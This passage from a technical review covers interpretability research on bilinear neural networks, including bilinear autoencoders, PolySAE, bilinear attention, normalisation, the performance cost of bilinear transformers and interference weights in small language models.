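Here Aⱼ is the matrix lⱼrⱼᵀ. The decoder reuses the same matrices and approximates xxᵀ by Σⱼ zⱼAⱼ. For an activation with 1,024 entries the table has about a million, but training never has to write it out, because the squared error expands to

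zᵀKz − 2zᵀz + |x|⁴, with K = (LLᵀ) ⊙ (RRᵀ)

where the rows of L and R are the vectors lⱼ and rⱼ. The latents have no ReLU and no cutoff. A penalty instead favours latents that respond strongly to a few inputs and weakly to the rest, whatever their overall scale.

Dooms and Gauderis trained these autoencoders on one layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. On their measure of activation density, Gaussian noise scores about 0.8 and a latent that responds to a single input scores 0. They could lower the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without raising the reconstruction error. They then combined latents that tended to work together, took the top three eigenvectors of each combination, and plotted activations in the resulting space. In one plot, the first digits of years form a circle. They inspected about 50 combinations, found structure beyond straight lines in roughly half, and published the most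 interesting ones.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms and colleagues compared three kinds of latent on a newer 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. An atomic latent is the square of one linear function, a composite latent is a weighted sum of a few squares, and a quadratic latent can combine any number of them. In every layer they tested, quadratic latents gave the lowest reconstruction error and atomic latents the highest. Five dimensions captured most of the typical composite latent, but most quadratic latents needed many more. The simple latents appeared only when the autoencoder's design required them, so they don't show that the language model itself organises its activations in such a simple way.

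The paper also gives a theorem that quadratic latents respond to exponentially fewer random inputs than linear ones. For unit vectors with 1,024 entries and a threshold of ½, the ratio is about 10⁻⁵⁶. But the theorem applies the same threshold to w·x and to its square. The square exceeds ½ only if w·x is above 0.71 or below −0.71, which is much stricter than w·x > ½. With equivalent thresholds, the squared latent would respond twice as often, because it counts both signs. The measured density is better evidence that the latents are sparse.

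Dooms and colleagues stress that one can analyse these latents from weights alone, meaning the autoencoder's weights rather than the language model's. Their language models don't have bilinear layers, and the autoencoders learn only from activations. The latents therefore describe how the activations are arranged, but don't show how the network computed them or what it does with them next. Dooms and colleagues consider causal ablation of the latents the most fruitful next step.

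Bilinear autoencoders would tell us more about a network whose layers are bilinear. Such a layer's output along any direction is ⟨Q, xxᵀ⟩, the sum of the entries of xxᵀ, each multiplied by the matching entry of Q. Substituting the autoencoder's approximation gives

xᵀQx ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ⟨Q, Aⱼ⟩

Each latent then contributes separately, with one coefficient computable from the weights. The cross interactions are within the latents instead of between them.

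### Products in the decoder

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, multiply dictionary features rather than raw activations. They keep the encoder of an ordinary sparse autoencoder but add products of two and three features to the decoder. Without the triple products, it computes

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢaᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ

where b, aᵢ and pᵢⱼ are learned vectors and λ is a learned number. The paper's main example is "Starbucks". An ordinary decoder can only add a "star" direction to a "coffee" direction, so it needs a separate feature for the company. The product term can add a third direction when both features are active. According to the paper, this separates a real compound from two ideas that merely occur together. But the product is nonzero whenever both features are active, for whatever reason, so any such separation has to come from the encoder.

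With 16,384 features there are 134 million pairs, too many for each to have its own vector. PolySAE therefore builds all the pair terms from a small number of shared squares, typically 64:

Σᵣ (uᵣ·z)²cᵣ

This is like an eigendecomposition over dictionary features that uses the same directions uᵣ for every output. It keeps the decoder small (about 3% more parameters on GPT-2 small), but it requires the interaction matrices of all the outputs to commute. In a bilinear layer, they usually don't.

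In their main test, Koromilas and colleagues took features from four language models with up to two billion parameters and trained classifiers to recognise topics, sentiment and similar properties from a single feature. Classifiers using PolySAE features scored about eight percentage points higher on average than those using features from ordinary sparse autoencoders, and reconstruction error was similar. The gains were over ten points on GPT-2 small, but only 0.7 to 4.7 points on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model.

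The evidence about the products is weaker. Their learned strengths hardly correlate with how often the two features occur together (0.06), so the decoder isn't just recording common pairs. For comparison, the paper gives a correlation of 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary features, but a high correlation is expected there because covariance is computed from joint activations. GPT-4o-mini, a language model used as a judge, rated 12% of 70,000 interactions as highly interpretable. In a steering experiment, Koromilas and colleagues added two features' directions to GPT-2's activations, which made the model more likely to produce the intended compound in 71% of 324 cases. These were the ordinary directions aᵢ and aⱼ, so the experiment didn't test the product terms.

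PolySAE also explains activations rather than weights. A product of two features in its decoder may improve the reconstruction even if the network never multiplies those features. One could check this in a bilinear layer, because the coefficients Tₐᵢⱼ show which features the layer multiplies. No published work appears to have made this comparison.

### What the exchange costs

Reconstruction errors matter more in a bilinear layer than in a linear one. Dooms and colleagues show that the relative squared error in xxᵀ is about twice the error in x if the reconstruction has the same length as x. A dictionary with an error of 0.15 in x, the best in the training-time experiment, would have an error of about 29% in xxᵀ. The same calculation gives 54% for a two-layer network, which multiplies four copies of the input, and 93% for a three-layer network, which multiplies eight. The effect on the network's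 output could be smaller or larger, depending on which directions the weights amplify.

In ordinary language models, researchers often represent the part that a learned dictionary misses as an extra "error node". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that removing these nodes from one kind of circuit severely disrupts the model. The readable part of the explanation therefore depends on a remainder that nobody has interpreted. Pruning eigenfeatures also leaves a remainder, but it consists of known eigenfeatures that a researcher can add back one at a time.

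Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Bilinear autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty shared 15% to 50% of their individual latents, though those with similar sparsity shared over 90% of the space their latents cover together. Dooms and colleagues conclude that it is more useful to ask which decomposition is easier to interpret than which is true. This variation is a serious problem for a hierarchy because two runs could give different lists of parts, and so different products, for the same weights.

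A feature's meaning can also depend on the rest of the dictionary. In absorption, a general feature stops responding to some of its cases because a more specific feature responds to them instead. If a feature for "wasn't" absorbed part of a general negation feature, the general feature's coefficients would no longer cover every negation, and a reader would have to combine several rows of the table to see the rule.

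Learned features may sometimes be unnecessary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, dictionaries that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. It finds that some of their features closely track single neurons of the original network, and it cites earlier work in which raw neurons sometimes gave circuits as sparse and faithful as learned features did. The networks studied are not bilinear, but a bilinear layer also has hidden units, each of which is a product of two linear functions. In the h₁h₂ example, three units are enough, one each for h₁ and h₂ and one in the next layer to multiply them. Reading these units would reveal the multiplication, although a trained network could compute the same function with units that are harder to interpret.

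### Linking dictionaries across layers

Nobody appears to have published a chain of dictionaries through several bilinear layers. The circuit for "not" lies within one layer. Dooms and Gauderis list tracing features through stacked autoencoders as future work, and the 2026 successor doesn't do this. The literature is also small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* counts only three substantive works on interpretability, including PolySAE and the study of bilinear layers by Pearce and colleagues.

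To chain dictionaries through a plain stack of bilinear layers, one would train a dictionary at every boundary and compute a table T for each layer. Each feature would then be a sum of products of features from the layer before, and every branch would share the same features, as in ODT. Bilinear autoencoders could be chained similarly. Each output of a layer is approximately a weighted sum of the latents zⱼ, so a quadratic latent at the next boundary is approximately a weighted sum of products zᵢzⱼ.

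ODT's ranking wouldn't carry over directly to a learned dictionary. It relies on orthogonal features, whose squared weights add up to the squared length of the whole tensor. When features overlap, large coefficients can cancel, so the size of a feature's coefficient no longer measures how much the network would lose without that feature.

Researchers have linked dictionaries across the layers of ordinary language models, but mainly through activations. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared features in adjacent layers statistically. Many features passed through from one layer to the next, while some resembled logical combinations of earlier features, the kind of structure a hierarchy of products should contain. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) fits the links by regression between consecutive layers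 of GPT-2 small, using 32,768 features per layer and activations from 8,551 sentences. Features in cross-layer transcoders read from one layer and help to predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a feature that persists doesn't have to be learned again at each layer.

A regression can link two features because they tend to occur together, even if the earlier one has no effect on the later one. In a bilinear network, by contrast, the coefficient Tₐᵢⱼ would be exactly zero if the layer didn't multiply directions i and j for output a. No one has yet measured how many of these coefficients are large, or whether the same few products would still explain a feature after two or three layers of reconstruction error.

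## How far does the approach reach into language models?

In a plain stack of bilinear layers, each layer takes as input only the output of the layer below. A transformer keeps one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) and has three parts that a plain stack lacks. A residual stream lets features skip layers, attention moves information between tokens, and normalisation keeps the vectors at a manageable size. The residual stream fits the algebra of bilinear layers exactly. Attention fits if its design is changed, and only some versions of normalisation fit.

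### The residual stream

A transformer layer adds its output to its input, and the running total is called the residual stream. If two bilinear layers compute the quadratic functions f and g, the stream goes from x to h = x + f(x), and then to y = h + g(h). A constant input of 1 already lets a layer pass a feature on unchanged by multiplying it by 1. The skip connection can therefore be written into the first row and column of each interaction matrix, so the eigenfeature tree and ODT still work.

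The hierarchy becomes less tidy, though. Write g(a, b) for the symmetric two-input form of g, so that g(h) = g(h, h). Then

y = x + f(x) + g(x, x) + 2g(x, f(x)) + g(f(x), f(x))

Only the last term multiplies first-layer features by each other. The term before it multiplies a first-layer feature by a raw input, and g(x, x) bypasses the first layer. The number of kinds of term grows from five with two layers to 20 with three, 230 with four and about 359 million with six. A plain stack without constants has only one kind at any depth. Many of these terms may be negligible, but someone still has to identify which ones.

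Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries the input's coordinates through every layer, which fixes the basis. ODT would instead choose a new basis at each layer, so it would describe a feature differently at each layer even if the feature simply stayed in the stream.

A layer can also correct a prediction that is already in the residual stream. In a one-layer transformer trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues found a strong negative eigenfeature that lowers the score for "swim" when the text contains words related to swimming. Other output words had similar eigenfeatures. The researchers suspect that these eigenfeatures cancel crude predictions from attention in favour of better ones. Someone who looked only at this layer might conclude that the model assigns a low probability to "swim" in a story about swimming.

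### Bilinear attention

An attention head computes a score for each pair of a current token t and an earlier token s. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to add up linear functions of the earlier tokens' vectors. Exponentials and division aren't polynomial, so bilinear attention drops the softmax and multiplies two separate scores:

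oₜ = Σₛ (xₜᵀM₁xₛ)(xₜᵀM₂xₛ)Nxₛ

The sum runs over the current token and all earlier ones, and M₁, M₂ and N come from the head's weights. Each term contains two copies of xₜ and three of xₛ, so the output has degree five. The attention weights can now be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

An eigendecomposition can't diagonalise a product of five vectors, but a singular value decomposition can split each score. If M₁ = Σᵢ σᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ and M₂ = Σⱼ τⱼcⱼdⱼᵀ, the head's output along a direction u is

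Σₛ Σᵢ Σⱼ σᵢτⱼ(aᵢ·xₜ)(cⱼ·xₜ)(bᵢ·xₛ)(dⱼ·xₛ)(n·xₛ), with n = Nᵀu

Every term multiplies two features of the current token by three features of one other token. A head of dimension 32 has up to 1,024 such terms for each token it reads from. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate the vectors used to compute the scores according to each token's position, keep the formula polynomial but make M₁ and M₂ depend on the distance between tokens.

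Degrees multiply from layer to layer. The table gives the highest degree a model can reach if each block has a bilinear layer, a bilinear attention layer or both.

| Blocks | Bilinear layers only | Bilinear attention only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 6 | 64 | 15,625 | 1 million |
| 12 | 4,096 | 244 million | 1 trillion |

GPT-2 small has 12 blocks, and a bilinear network of that depth would compute a polynomial of high degree. Keeping the layers separate still stores the polynomial compactly, and tensor similarity can still compare two such polynomials. But it is hard for a person to trace one late feature back to the input words, because the number of possible paths grows with the degree.

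### Normalisation

Doubling the input to a stack of six plain bilinear layers multiplies the output by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 quintillion. Training is unstable when outputs can grow this fast, so transformers rescale their vectors. The common method, RMSNorm, divides each vector by its root mean square r, which differs from input to input.

Normalisation divides a layer's input x by a scale r that depends on x. For a bilinear layer B without a constant, B(x/r) = B(x)/r², so normalisation changes only the overall scale of the layer's products. In a residual stream, however, the result is x + B(x)/r². The weights still determine which products exist, but the size of those products relative to the old features depends on r and therefore varies with the input.

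The house-number classifier avoided this problem because its normaliser was a fixed average that could be folded into the weights. For a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divided every final vector in the sequence by the size of the first token's final vector. The first token can attend only to itself, so this number depends only on which token comes first, and dividing every score by it keeps the scores in the same order.

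*TensorLens* (2026) writes an entire ordinary transformer as one linear operator that depends on the input. The operator changes with each text, so this approach doesn't yield a single set of products that holds for every input.

### What bilinear transformers cost in performance

The largest comparison is by Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. He trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of layer (bilinear or SwiGLU) and attention (bilinear or softmax). SwiGLU is the gated layer used in many current language models. The choice of layer made almost no difference to how much training a model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Bilinear attention required slightly more training, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data than the standard one.

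Bilinear attention also added 10% more parameters, and Riggs assumed that all the models ran equally fast per step, although softmax attention benefited from optimised GPU code. In earlier runs at about the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. He suspects that the training recipe he borrowed was tuned for softmax attention at that size. He estimates that bilinear attention could be anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. His models also normalised the queries and keys (the vectors used to compute attention scores), which he says puts a small part of the models outside the polynomial framework.

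Bilinear attention could need less computation on long texts. The product of two scores equals a single dot product between longer vectors, so a head can keep a running total over past tokens instead of comparing every pair. This saves computation once the text is longer than the square of the head's dimension, which is 16,384 tokens for a head of dimension 128 (Riggs's post gives 1,600, apparently a slip). Beyond that length, bilinear attention also becomes less expressive, because the rank of its table of attention weights can't exceed the square of the head's dimension.

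Pearce and colleagues had earlier tested bilinear layers with ordinary softmax attention in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. ReGLU is a gated layer that uses ReLU.

| Final loss after | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes, but each pass took longer, so it had no advantage given equal training time. The advantage could return if data is scarce. Dooms and colleagues found that ReLU networks kept improving with more passes over the same data, while χ-nets sometimes did not.

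In June 2024, Pearce and colleagues also tried making an existing model bilinear. They used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and had been trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its gates compute z · sigmoid(βz) with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the gate becomes z/2 and the layer is bilinear. They fine-tuned the model on about 105 million tokens, once with β set to 0 at the start and once with β lowered gradually to 0. Both runs ended at the same loss.

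Pearce and colleagues later ran a longer test, in which they lowered β to 0 over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. A control received the same training with its gates unchanged. The converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion took little training, since the 400 million tokens were about 0.013% of the original training data. But it changed only the gated layers, leaving TinyLlama's softmax attention and normalisation in place, and the researchers did not interpret the converted model.

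Performance is therefore not the most pressing obstacle at the sizes tested, though nobody has shown that this holds for models hundreds of times larger.

### What researchers have read from the weights

A one-layer model can be partly read from its weights. In their story model, Pearce and colleagues looked for patterns in which an earlier word and the current word together predict the next one. For each attention head, they took the head's linear effect on the earlier word and read off how the bilinear layer multiplies it with the current word. Among the patterns that predict a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights in one head joined a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "shout", to a comma or colon. This analysis covers what the head passes on but not when it attends to the verb, because the algebra does not include the softmax scores.

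The same model also had large weights for strange word pairs. Pearce and colleagues thought noise or the limited rank of the interaction matrices might be responsible, and left the question for later work.

The analysis of the six-layer model covered one bilinear layer at a time, as in the circuit for "not". The two-layer attention model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues is polynomial apart from its single normalising number, but it has only 2.9 million parameters and no bilinear layers outside attention. They compared the model at 101 stages of training and found that tensor similarity showed sharp transitions that other measures blurred, but they did not identify which mechanisms had changed. They call tracing and comparing individual paths through deeper models a natural next step.

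### Why the largest weights can mislead

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study from Anthropic (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), offers a likely explanation for the strange word pairs. The researchers examined an ordinary one-layer transformer with ReLU and softmax, not a bilinear one. They multiplied its matrices to get "virtual weights", each of which gives the direct effect of one token or feature on another.

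The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model correctly predicts a final "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" anywhere in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because the direct path, attention and the ReLU layer all give it a fairly high score, although each gives its highest score to a different wrong token.

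Such weights arise because the model has too few dimensions to set every connection separately. With 4,096 tokens, there are 16.8 million direct token-to-token weights, but the model builds them from two matrices with 2.1 million entries in total. Improving one connection therefore alters others. Training does little to correct a bad connection if its two ends never occur together or if other paths reliably outweigh it. Turner and colleagues call these useless and harmful connections interference weights.

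They measured a weight's effectiveness by how much it changes the model's predictions on real text, and its helpfulness by how much the loss rises when they remove it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moved "E" to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often than "E" does. Size was a better guide for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where the largest weights were also among the most useful.

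Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But writing out every connection had expanded the model from 2.9 million weights to 331 million, so about 50 million remained even after the 85% cut. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that better pruning alone is unlikely to produce a short description, and that researchers need to choose better features.

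Bilinear models are probably vulnerable to the same problem. A dictionary's coefficients for pairs of features far outnumber the independent entries of the interaction matrix they come from, so some large coefficients may connect features that never occur together. Nobody appears to have measured how many do. Eigenvalues and ODT's rankings don't depend on real text, so they can't separate useful connections from interference. Measuring effectiveness could help, but it requires a dataset.

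### Where the work stood in 2026

Later in 2026, Riggs wrote that he could not yet interpret a bilinear transformer the size of GPT-2 small. He was trying to reverse-engineer a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks, and he found even these very hard despite the architecture's advantages.

Riggs sees this as a reason to continue. Bilinear models are the easier case, so someone who can't explain how a bilinear model does a task is unlikely to explain how an ordinary transformer does it. He also thinks bilinear models can be useful without replacing the largest systems. In his post on performance, he argues that a smaller model built for one task, such as driving a car, could be worth some loss of efficiency if people could verify how it works. By his rough count, only four or five people were working on this full time.

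Riggs lists scale invariance as one of the technical advantages, meaning that a larger input uses the same circuits in the same proportions. This is true of a plain bilinear stack without constants. A residual stream breaks it because it adds x to B(x), and doubling x doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

Dooms and colleagues, the Antwerp and Brussels group that developed χ-nets, said in April 2025 that they were working on modern architectures and generative models. They do not appear to have published an ODT analysis of a transformer since then.

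A search of preprints and the wider web up to December 2026 found no eigenfeature hierarchy spanning several layers of a language model.
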